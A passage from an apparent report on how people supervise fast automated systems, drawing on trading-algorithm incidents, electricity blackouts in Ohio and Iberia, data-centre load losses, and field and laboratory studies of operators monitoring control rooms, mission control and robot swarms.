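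Staff on the execution desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction ended. They saw the rejected sale only afterwards. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, which cost the firm $2.7 million. The trader had not told the desk that the orders belonged together, and the monitoring tool did not link them. The tool also did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. Like the warehouse controller's map, it showed each item correctly but not how the items were related.

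In May 2021 the firm's software began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and the firm had stopped the orders by 2:45, after the software had sent 1,066,493 of them. At that rate the orders had lasted about half an hour, so the exchange probably took about 12 minutes to notice. The firm's monitoring raised no alarm because a software bug had switched off the check that should have triggered it. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm stops working, and in this case it was someone outside the firm.

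### Limits that act without waiting for a person

In all these cases a program could do great damage before a person understood what was happening. Trading firms and exchanges therefore use automatic limits. A hard block rejects an order before it leaves the firm. A kill switch stops a program that is already trading and usually cancels its open orders. A person can trigger it, or the firm can set it to trigger automatically at a certain level of losses. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, in one share or in the whole market, after a large price move.

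Knight and Citigroup both had automatic safeguards, but not in the parts of their trading operations where the failures occurred. Knight's automatic shutdown covered some strategies of one trading group, but not the software that failed. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on orders above a set total value since 2013, but its London desk had no such block.

The level of the limit matters too. London's hard block for a single share was $2 billion, and the firm cut it to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended an order if the share's price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets were turbulent in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

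The E-Mini's five-second pause is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. The price had fallen by 1.7% in the 15 seconds before it, too fast for a supervisor to diagnose the problem and intervene. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more often, each followed by an auction in which buyers and sellers submit orders before trading restarts, so that speed matters less. But the E-Mini pause is a single case, and nobody knows whether the price would have recovered without it.

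The crisis in individual shares minutes later is evidence that halts can also do harm. The exchange's pause had stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the trading firms' own pauses removed many buyers but left the sellers in place. Market-wide circuit breakers existed but did not trigger. The SEC and the exchanges responded with a new breaker that stopped trading in a share on all US markets for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They also considered banning trades outside a set price range while letting other trades continue.

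Critics also argue that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. If traders expect a halt at a 5% loss and the market is down 4%, they may rush to sell while they still can. The Flash Crash is a poor test of this effect, since few traders would fear being unable to sell for five seconds.

A common example is the market-wide circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. On the second occasion, the market reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. This looks like a rush to sell, but prices might also have kept falling for the reasons that had triggered the first halt, and only a small further fall was needed to reach the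 second limit.

### How well firms control their programs now

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All of them had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and many had set up these checks so that an order that failed one could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in human oversight. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff had a limited understanding of how they worked. Sometimes a few people had to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations, or formal confirmations, with two of the ten firms to make sure they made progress.

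The review relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings. These sources can show whether a firm has a hard block, but not whether its staff would notice an unusual problem in time. The review also looked at firms one by one, while the Flash Crash arose from interactions between firms.

Some firms test their programs against records of past market stress, which the FCA counts as good practice. If a test only replays the records, it misses the program's effect on the market, because recorded prices and volumes do not react to the program's orders. The selling program of 2010 could have passed such a test, because the replay would not have included the extra trading that its sales set off.

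## Incident reports: electricity grids

Devices on an electricity grid also react to one another faster than people can follow. All the generators on an alternating-current grid run in step at one frequency, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency rises when they produce more power than customers use and falls when they produce less. Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage around it when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Protective relays disconnect a line or a generator when the current, voltage or frequency could damage it, but each disconnection changes the conditions for everything still running. When a line drops out, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload.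 When a generator drops out, the frequency falls, and the voltage rises if the generator was absorbing reactive power or falls if it was supplying it. Other relays may then disconnect more equipment, until the whole grid collapses.

### The silent alarms of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people without power in eight US states and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which investigated the blackout for both governments, concluded that it was preventable.

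| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:13 | A FirstEnergy operator is concerned about low voltages and asks for more reactive power |
| about 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27 |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:19 | The neighbouring utility calls again about the 14:27 event |
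| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio |

The alarm program normally alerted operators when equipment changed to a problem state. It stopped working at 14:14 without notifying them. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, so an operator who opened the right display could have found the lines that were out of service. But the operators relied on alarms to know when to look, and the screen looked the same as it did when nothing was wrong.

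Because they trusted the absence of alarms, they also discounted warnings from outside. Before the 15:19 call, the neighbouring utility had confirmed at the substation that the line had disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that no alarms had come in, so there was no problem. Low voltages did not worry the dispatchers much either. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that they consistently described the day's voltages as low but in line with past ones.

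The server that ran FirstEnergy's alarm program failed at 14:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. The first failure automatically paged the company's computer staff, but the operators did not know about it. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that its programs were running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

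The Task Force listed inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy among the main causes. It found that the company had no procedures to ensure that operators always knew whether their critical monitoring tools were working, or to test those tools properly after a repair. Communication between the computer staff and the control room was also poor, and operators had no backup tool that showed the state of the grid.

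The regional coordinator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid from outside, also had software trouble that afternoon. To correct an error, an analyst had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid, and then forgot to switch them back on. The program did not work properly again until about two minutes before the final cascade.

The base-rate calculation for deadlock alarms, in which silence almost always meant there was no deadlock, assumed that the detector was running. Once the detector has stopped, silence carries no information, and a supervisor who has learned to trust it is worse off than one who never had an alarm. Engineers can guard against this with a regular test signal and a separate program that raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive.

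BTW Media disputes a popular account that blames the blackout on the fault in the alarm software, because the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05 and became uncontrollable only after another hour of line losses. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC, now a Corporation), the industry body that set the grid's reliability rules, also objected to blaming a program or a tree. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do. The alarm fault disconnected no lines, but it took away most of the time the operators had to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area.

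### How operators detect oscillations

Spanish operators noticed the first signs of trouble on 28 April 2025 and responded within minutes, but mainland Spain and Portugal still lost all power at 12:33 p.m. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its 472-page final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises it.

The early signs were oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. Between 12:03 and 12:08, each full swing took about 1.6 seconds. Between 12:19 and 12:22, the swings took about five seconds each and involved much of the continent.

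Ordinary control-room measurements arrive every few seconds, so they can miss an entire 1.6-second swing or show it as random jitter. Phasor measurement units take dozens of precisely time-stamped readings a second, so engineers can compare distant sites and see which ones swing in opposite directions. The trade journal Modern Power Systems reports that such measurements suggested generators in north-eastern Spain were swinging against others in south-western Spain and Portugal during the 12:03 oscillation.

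Slides by the engineer Janusz Bialek, in EPRG (2026), attribute the 12:03 oscillation to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant and describe the 12:19 oscillation as a well-known pattern in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe. A natural oscillation like this fades if the grid has enough damping, which engineers express as a damping ratio. At 5%, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before. At zero the swings stay the same size, and below zero they grow.

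Growing power swings leave operators little time to respond. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an oscillation that blacked out much of the western US in August 1996. The power swings on the lines between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds, doubling roughly every 12 seconds. The loss of two other lines had earlier cut the damping from about 8% to 2%.

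Reconnecting lines is therefore a common remedy, and several operators in the western US have standing instructions to do so. It worked again in April 2026, after a utility disconnected a line for maintenance in an area with several solar plants. The resulting oscillation spread across part of the eastern US and died out once the line was reconnected. The effect on damping depends on the line, however. In a model of the 1996 grid, removing either of two lines between Oregon and California lowered the damping from 4.8% to about 2%, but removing a third line lowered it to −4%.

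### A remedy that raised the voltage

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to reduce Spain's exports to France and switch in 11 Spanish lines, according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. The damping rose from near zero to about 6% at around 12:08, and again from near zero to about 4% at around 12:21.

Both measures also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is live and uses more of it as it carries more power, so a lightly loaded line supplies more than it uses. The reconnected lines added to the supply, and lower exports reduced what the existing lines used. The voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations, and operators had responded by disconnecting some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about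 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.

The voltage was still within its permitted range then. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, concludes from the repeated oscillations that morning that the operators treated the symptoms but left the underlying cause in place. Their actions did stop the oscillations, though, which was necessary.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise, and over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
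| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power begin to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
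| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power (measured in megavars) in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that when these plants reduced their output by 500 megawatts, they stopped absorbing roughly 100 megavars. The disconnection near Granada removed another 165 megavars of absorption at once. Each loss pushed the voltage higher at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

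Automatic safeguards disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as designed. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and it tends to raise the voltage further.

Much of the chain fits the definition of a coordination failure, since the renewable plants followed the rules of the time and one plant's disconnection triggered the next. But several large conventional generators provided less voltage control than required, and some plants' relays had lower voltage limits than the rules allowed. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable requirements.

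Red Eléctrica (2026), which runs the Spanish grid, says the report proves that no cause of the blackout was attributable to it. However, the panel states that it did not set out to assign responsibility, and the causes it lists include the manual operation of shunt reactors. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects two explanations offered by some commentators: renewable energy itself and a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, but larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

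### What the Spanish operators could not see

Just before the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the transmission grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses and well below Spain's limit of 435. A relay often measures the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be higher than on the grid. Even an operator who watched the grid's voltage constantly would have seen an acceptable number when a relay was about to act.

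The companies that run the local grids also could not see the output of solar units below one megawatt in real time, and neither they nor the national operators could control most of these units. When the voltage rose, many rooftop units switched themselves off and their households began drawing power from the grid, which looks to an operator like rising demand. Net demand from the local grids rose by about 317 megawatts in the last minute before the Granada disconnection, and the panel attributes part of the rise to rooftop solar. It established the link afterwards with data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar units to the grid.

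Digital Substation reports that the grid also had too few phasor measurement units, which take fast measurements, for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* adds that the panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

The high voltage that helped to cause the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was too brief to meet the official criteria for a grid incident. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a part of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), but a voltage violation has to last more than 30 seconds to count. None of the oscillations met any incident criterion either. Regulators use these criteria to classify incidents afterwards, not to alert control rooms, but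 a real-time alarm with the same 30-second delay would also have missed the high voltage.

The panel recommends more phasor measurement units, with software that detects an oscillation, locates its source and prompts a quick response. Locating the source matters most when a single plant is forcing the oscillation, because operators could then disconnect that plant instead of rearranging the grid around it. The panel also wants operators to see their reactive power reserves in real time, and to see small generators down to the level of local lines.

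For earlier warning, the panel also recommends that grid operators use indicators of a weakened grid and investigate each unexpected disconnection of a generator, even if it caused no harm. A relay with a bad setting might disconnect a plant several times on ordinary days before it contributes to a blackout. Such investigations would capture some of the near misses that incident reports usually leave out. The panel's recommendations are voluntary.

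Albustami and Taha propose a more direct warning. Their software takes possible next events, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator reconnecting a line, and calculates whether the voltage at any relay would exceed its limit before the available controls could respond. In simulations, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the time it examined. It could have warned operators about a remedy before they used it, but it needs each plant's relay settings. Without them, it can only report that it cannot guarantee the plant is safe.

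### Data centres that disconnect together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a power line in the eastern US. Automatic switches at each end tried three times to restore the line, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault remained, so the grid had six brief faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand disappeared from the grid.

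NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of this to a rule in the data centres' own equipment. Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage dips, and many also count the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

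Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss of demand and responded only after the data centres had stopped drawing power from the grid. They returned the voltage to normal by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power.

A much larger loss followed in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern US, reports that a fault on one line prompted data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The total was about 3,800 megawatts according to preliminary figures, the largest such loss in PJM's history. Operators reduced generation and rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid stayed reliable.

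The 2024 loss was mainly a common-cause failure, because each data centre would have disconnected after three dips even if it had been the only one on the grid. The second wave in 2026 was a coordination failure, because those data centres reacted to the high voltage that others had caused by disconnecting.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data centres' power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that none of the individual settings was wrong. Switching to a battery costs almost nothing, while losing power to the computers is very expensive, so a cautious setting makes sense for each building. Companies then copied their designs from one site to the next. Savalia adds that a data centre's own event log records a switch to battery as a success. A supervisor at one site would find nothing to report, and the failure shows only when someone adds up the demand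 across a region.

### Which failures a faster supervisor could have stopped

FirstEnergy's operators had the best chance of preventing the larger blackout, because they had an hour between the first major line loss at 15:05 and the start of the uncontrollable cascade, and they could cut off customers to relieve the remaining lines. A working alarm would have given them the information they needed, and so would taking the phone calls more seriously. Even then, they might not have blacked out part of Cleveland in time, because a supervisor has to be confident of a diagnosis before causing a smaller blackout to prevent a bigger one.

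The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so nobody could have saved Spain's grid by noticing the final cascade sooner. It recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. The ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and 12:32 were long enough for a person to act, but the voltage was within its limits. To detect the problem then, operators would have needed a different measurement, such as the remaining reactive reserve or the distance to the relays' limits. With that warning, they could have connected more reactors.

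The data-centre losses left operators even less time to act. In 2024, an operator would have had to recognise the pattern and stop the attempts to restore the line within 16 seconds of the first dip, without knowing that the data centres were counting the dips. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that such losses and oscillations occur within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

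People had time to respond between the incidents. NERC published its explanation of the counting rule in January 2025, and another loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed that February, 17 months before the one in July 2026. Investigators understood the problem, but NERC's standards did not apply to data centres, so they could not order data centres to change their settings, and the fifth step of detection took years.

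NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, calls for grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings and install fault recorders at their sites, and for control rooms to set up direct communication with the data centres. Companies must report what they have done but need not follow the advice. Texas's own requirements for staying connected through brief faults became binding in August. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a fault until 2027.

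## Field studies of supervisors at work

Incident reports cover the days when detection failed, but on most days supervisors deal with problems before anyone has to write a report. To learn how they do it, researchers have to watch and interview them at work, or collect accounts of errors that somebody caught. Their studies suggest that, besides responding to alarms, experienced people compare sources of information, listen to colleagues and notice when something expected doesn't happen. The evidence is strongest that they compare sources and weakest that they notice missing activity.

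### Searching for information in nuclear control rooms

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth and colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation. One control room relied almost entirely on analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, Roth notes a common assumption that normal operation is calm, and that monitoring it is therefore like the vigilance tasks Bainbridge cited, in which very little happens.

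The nuclear plant operators had a different problem. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) report in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* that the hard part was finding and following up the relevant changes among many that didn't matter. A warehouse controller has the same difficulty when two deadlocked robots stand among thirty that are giving way normally. Roth concludes that monitoring a plant is more like solving problems than keeping watch.

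Operators at both plants adapted the control room to help them, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They made important information stand out, removed meaningless changes and created information the designers had not planned to provide. They also shifted some mental work onto the equipment. For instance, an operator could move an alarm limit close to a tank's current level, so that even a small change would set off the alarm, or leave a note on a panel as a reminder to check a valve.

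Adaptations like these can also become hazards if nobody reverses them. The analyst who switched off the grid software's automatic runs in 2003 had a good reason, and so did the Citigroup staff who raised a price threshold during turbulent markets. Both changes were still in place when the controls were needed.

The same research programme later moved to a more automated plant with more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes about 88 hours of observing 11 operators there. The operators managed their own workload to keep it within what they could handle. The queueing model of a remote assistant does not allow for this, because requests arrive whether or not the assistant is ready. The computerised control room also required operators to know more about the interface itself. This matters for applying the earlier findings to modern fleets, because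 *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) already described the first two control rooms as older ones.

Observers of normal operation see how people search, but they may not see a single serious fault in 88 hours. Interviews are limited because experts cannot always explain what they noticed. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched nuclear operators handle simulated faults in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays at the right moment, and the observers couldn't tell what had prompted him. The operators gave only vague answers when asked.

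### Overhearing trouble in mission control

Space shuttle controllers relied heavily on listening to one another's conversations. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods (1999), in *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed them for over 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 training simulations. About 16 controllers sat in the front room, each responsible for one part of the shuttle's systems or operations, with specialists supporting them from back rooms. They talked over voice loops, audio channels that many people can hear at once. A controller typically listened to at least four loops while speaking on only one. These included loops for the flight director's conversations with the front room, communication with the astronauts, the controller's own support staff, and controllers whose systems affected one another.

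In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. She listened to the astronauts for anything unusual and to the flight director's loop to hear whether other controllers had strange data. Meanwhile, she warned a colleague whose system was related to hers and discussed the readings with her own staff. She understood the readings only because she then overheard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power circuit had failed.

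Overhearing also shortened the fifth step of detection, in which news reaches someone who can act. During a real launch, a back-room specialist noticed that the shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. The specialist and the front-room controller each estimated the rate, compared answers and settled on 0.3 to 0.6% a minute, below the 1% at which the crew would have had to abort the ascent. Everyone heard the front-room controller report the leak to the flight director, and many immediately began listening to the mechanical team's own loop. The team at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. The flight director soon asked every controller how that would affect their system, and those who had listened in had already had time to work it out.

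Controllers also learned from the amount of talk on the voice loops. When a fault spread from one system to the next, each affected team began its own diagnosis, so controllers could follow the cascade by how busy the loops became. A surge in requests from robotaxis is a similar sign.

Patterson and colleagues argue that letting all controllers see one another's screens would not have worked as well. The screens showed raw values such as temperatures and pressures, which controllers had to compare with the normal range for the circumstances from memory. On the loops, they heard the conclusion of someone who had already made that comparison for their own system. Off-duty controllers seem to have agreed, because they preferred to follow one launch by listening to the loops in an empty room rather than watching from the observation deck.

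Patterson and colleagues cite two studies that found similar habits elsewhere. In London Underground control rooms, controllers spoke their schedule changes aloud in a crisis, and colleagues nearby noted the ones that affected them. On aircraft carriers, experienced crew members paid little attention to most of the radio chatter but reacted to almost anything that didn't fit their expectations. To do this, a crew member has to know what normal chatter sounds like and compare what they hear with it.

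The shuttle study explains how voice loops can help, but it had no comparison group of controllers working without them, so it can't show how much time they saved. The loops also suited an organisation in which every system had its own expert. Ten robotaxi assistants on a shared loop might hear only ten ordinary questions about ten cars. A loop helps only if someone recognises trouble and mentions it, and the listeners take it seriously. FirstEnergy's operators failed to take the warning calls seriously in 2003.

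Understanding a problem can also take much longer than noticing it. On another mission, the mechanical team saw unexpectedly high pressure in a fuel pump. The crew tried five interventions, with contradictory results. Over several days, the controllers and engineers came up with 19 possible explanations, including a fuel leak that could have started a fire on re-entry, before settling on water that had frozen in the fuel line and thawed. Knight Capital had far less time, because it was losing about $10 million a minute.

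### How a trading firm caught its errors

Researchers can use near-miss reports to count how people detect problems. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human factors in financial trading*, set up a voluntary, anonymous error-reporting system at an energy trading firm. It collected about 750 usable reports in two years, or roughly 1% of the firm's transactions. In 70% of the reports, the error was caught before it did damage, and 90% of the reports involved more than one team.

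Leaver read all the reports and sorted their causes into six categories, and Reader independently coded half of them. A report could fall into several categories. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Slips and memory lapses, such as typing an extra digit, appeared in 61% of the reports, poor situation awareness in 51% and poor teamwork in 40%. A slip on its own usually ended as a near miss, while problems with awareness and teamwork together most often ended in an actual failure. However, the coders knew how each incident had ended, and poor awareness is easier to see in a story that ends badly.

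A follow-up, *Near misses in financial trading* (2018), looked at what had gone right in 1,000 near misses. The researchers credited teamwork in 65% of them, situation awareness in 46%, and detection by a computer system in only about 8%.

In one incident, staff who checked the traders' books each morning found a £93,000 gap between the firm's database and their own calculation. The estimated value of a past deal had changed overnight, when it should have stayed fixed. A software crash had deleted some of the settings behind the estimate, and the program was using out-of-date ones. The staff caught the error by comparing two figures and asking why they differed, much as the Citigroup trader did when a second screen showed a bet in the wrong direction.

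More than half of these teamwork cases fell under roles and responsibilities, which includes one person checking another's work as part of the job. The researchers credited communication in only about one near miss in ten. This is good evidence that routine cross-checks catch errors, but weaker evidence that informal talk does. Conversation may have caught more errors than the reports show, though, because a trader who corrects a colleague within seconds has little reason to fill in a form.

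The 8% for computer systems is probably too low for a similar reason, since staff may not report an order that software rejected automatically. The reports also leave out every error that nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of errors people catch. In the follow-up, the coders agreed only moderately on teamwork and awareness, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.55, so its percentages are approximate. Most of the errors began with a person's slip or a faulty tool, and a mistyped price is easier to catch than two programs that each trade correctly but together push the price down.

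### One person and a hundred robots

Military field exercises come closer to the supervision of a modern fleet. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied exercises at US Army urban training sites, part of a programme run by the military research agency DARPA. One "swarm commander" directed a mixed group of robots. Each exercise used more vehicles than the one before, and the last used more than 100.

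The commander didn't drive any of the vehicles. In Oregon State University's account, Adams compares the job to an American football quarterback's, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. Using plays changes the fan-out calculation, which counts one interaction per robot. If a single play sends ten vehicles around a building, the commander needs one interaction instead of ten, as long as the vehicles can coordinate the details among themselves.

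Adams and colleagues had commanders rate their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, while an algorithm estimated their overall workload from five components. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the commander still completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind. Self-ratings taken every ten minutes could easily have missed such short peaks.

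The exercises show that a trained person can direct 100 robots through a mission. They are weaker evidence about whether that person can detect coordination failures, because a mission can succeed even if the commander never notices that three vehicles are blocking one another. Losing three vehicles may not matter much in a large swarm, but in a warehouse they could close an aisle, and a few minutes of overload would be enough for a queue to form behind them. The commander also belonged to the team that had put the system together, and a newly hired supervisor would probably find the work harder. The effect of fleet size is difficult to separate from that of weather or terrain in the field, so researchers such as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, vary the number of simulated drones in controlled experiments.

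DARPA's underground robot competition allowed each team only one supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a team whose ground robots and drones searched tunnels and buildings for objects such as mobile phones. The robots identified objects in camera images, estimated their positions and sent reports to a base station, which merged reports that seemed to describe the same object. The supervisor could view the image alongside the robot's map and path, and correct the object's type or location before submitting the report for points.

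This arrangement lets the supervisor check each label against the picture, so a wrong label is easy to spot. A wrong position is harder to spot, because a robot that has lost track of where it is will misplace both its map and the object. But each robot worked out its own position separately, so a corridor that appears twice in the merged map could reveal that one of them was lost.

None of these researchers watched warehouse floor controllers or robotaxi assistants. The closest warehouse case is the deployment team that found its simulator's mistake by watching human pickers, but that team didn't study supervisors.

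### Noticing that nothing has happened

Supervisors can treat a missing event as a warning only if they know when to expect it, as shuttle controllers often did. During a launch, an astronaut read each command back to the ground, so controllers would have noticed a missing reply within seconds. Engine sensor problems had cut the previous mission short, and many controllers were listening for the same trouble on the next one. Once the engine controller reported normal performance, they could turn their attention elsewhere. If that report hadn't come, they would have had reason to ask about it.

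Missing activity could plausibly alert an expert in this way, but the shuttle researchers did not count cases in which it did, and the trading reports had no separate category for it. Some of the incidents described earlier are more direct examples, such as the people in San Francisco who realised that the cars around them had not moved for 20 minutes. They were stuck in the jam themselves, so they needed no expertise to notice.

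The underground robots had no such schedule. They often drove beyond radio range and kept exploring on their own, dropping communication beacons to extend the network. When a robot went quiet, the supervisor could not tell from the silence alone whether it was mapping a new tunnel or lying on its side. If each robot had an agreed time to come back into range, the supervisor would know when to start worrying, but the robots would have somewhat less time to explore.

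## Experiments on people watching robot teams and swarms

Unlike researchers in the field, experimenters can choose which robot fails and when, so they can count how many people notice. Many of these experiments use swarms, which are large groups of robots that each follow simple rules about their neighbours, usually without a central controller. The rules can make hundreds of robots gather, spread out or travel together, although no robot has a plan for the whole group. Warehouse software keeps track of each robot's next destination, but a swarm's supervisor often has to judge whether the swarm is working properly from its movement alone.

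### How group size affects what people notice

Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map in a flock. The drones came in four colours. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared, and at the end the viewer reported its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched about 100 clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the flock grew or shrank by at most two drones between clips. In the second, 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24 drones, and the flock could change by up to 16 drones between clips.

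Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. People were less accurate when the flock had just grown by eight or twelve drones than when its size had stayed the same, and slightly more accurate when it had shrunk by that much. After a small decrease, workload tended to stay higher than usual for the new flock size, as if some of the earlier effort lingered, while after a small increase it was the same as usual or lower. These workload differences disappeared after larger changes.

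Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers enlarge swarms in small steps and shrink them in large ones. Ratings of seven-second clips are limited evidence for this advice, especially since the small steps that felt easier did not make people more accurate. The task also involved only one kind of fault, a vanished drone, which the researchers note software could often flag in practice. They used the task only to measure how many moving objects a person can keep track of.

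In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people each sat beside a 2.2 by 1.6 metre arena that held 15 small, real robots. Between 1 and 15 of the robots drove around at random while the rest stood still. Participants had to keep the moving robots inside the arena using a single button, which made all of them spin and change direction. Each person completed 24 trials, which covered eight group sizes and lasted one, three or five minutes.

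More moving robots made the task feel harder and more exciting. With one robot, time seemed to pass more slowly than with any larger number, and people were generally less absorbed. This fits Bainbridge's concern about watching a source where little happens. However, the researchers measured how supervision felt and did not measure what people noticed or missed.

The FleetScape trial tested awareness more directly. Six pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute sessions. Xu and colleagues paused each session three times, hid the display and asked how many drones had stopped, why they had stopped, and how many would probably stop in the next minute. The pilots' average score was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Nearly all the drop came between five and ten drones, a range the researchers consider manageable.

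The questions probably also became harder. Drones lost their GPS signal more often in larger fleets, so a pilot with ten drones had more stoppages to remember than one with five. Hussein and Abbass note that researchers can't use this method in a real mission, because the pauses would interrupt the work and nobody would know the correct answers in advance.

Meanwhile, larger fleets inspected more points in total. The average per drone was 39.6, 38.2 and 32.1 for the three fleet sizes, or about 198, 382 and 482 for the whole fleet. A manager who saw only the totals would have preferred fifteen drones and would have had no sign that the pilots were losing track of them. Even the lower output per drone at fifteen may not indicate poor supervision, because the buildings had only 532 points and the drones were running out of work.

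### Recognising what a swarm is doing

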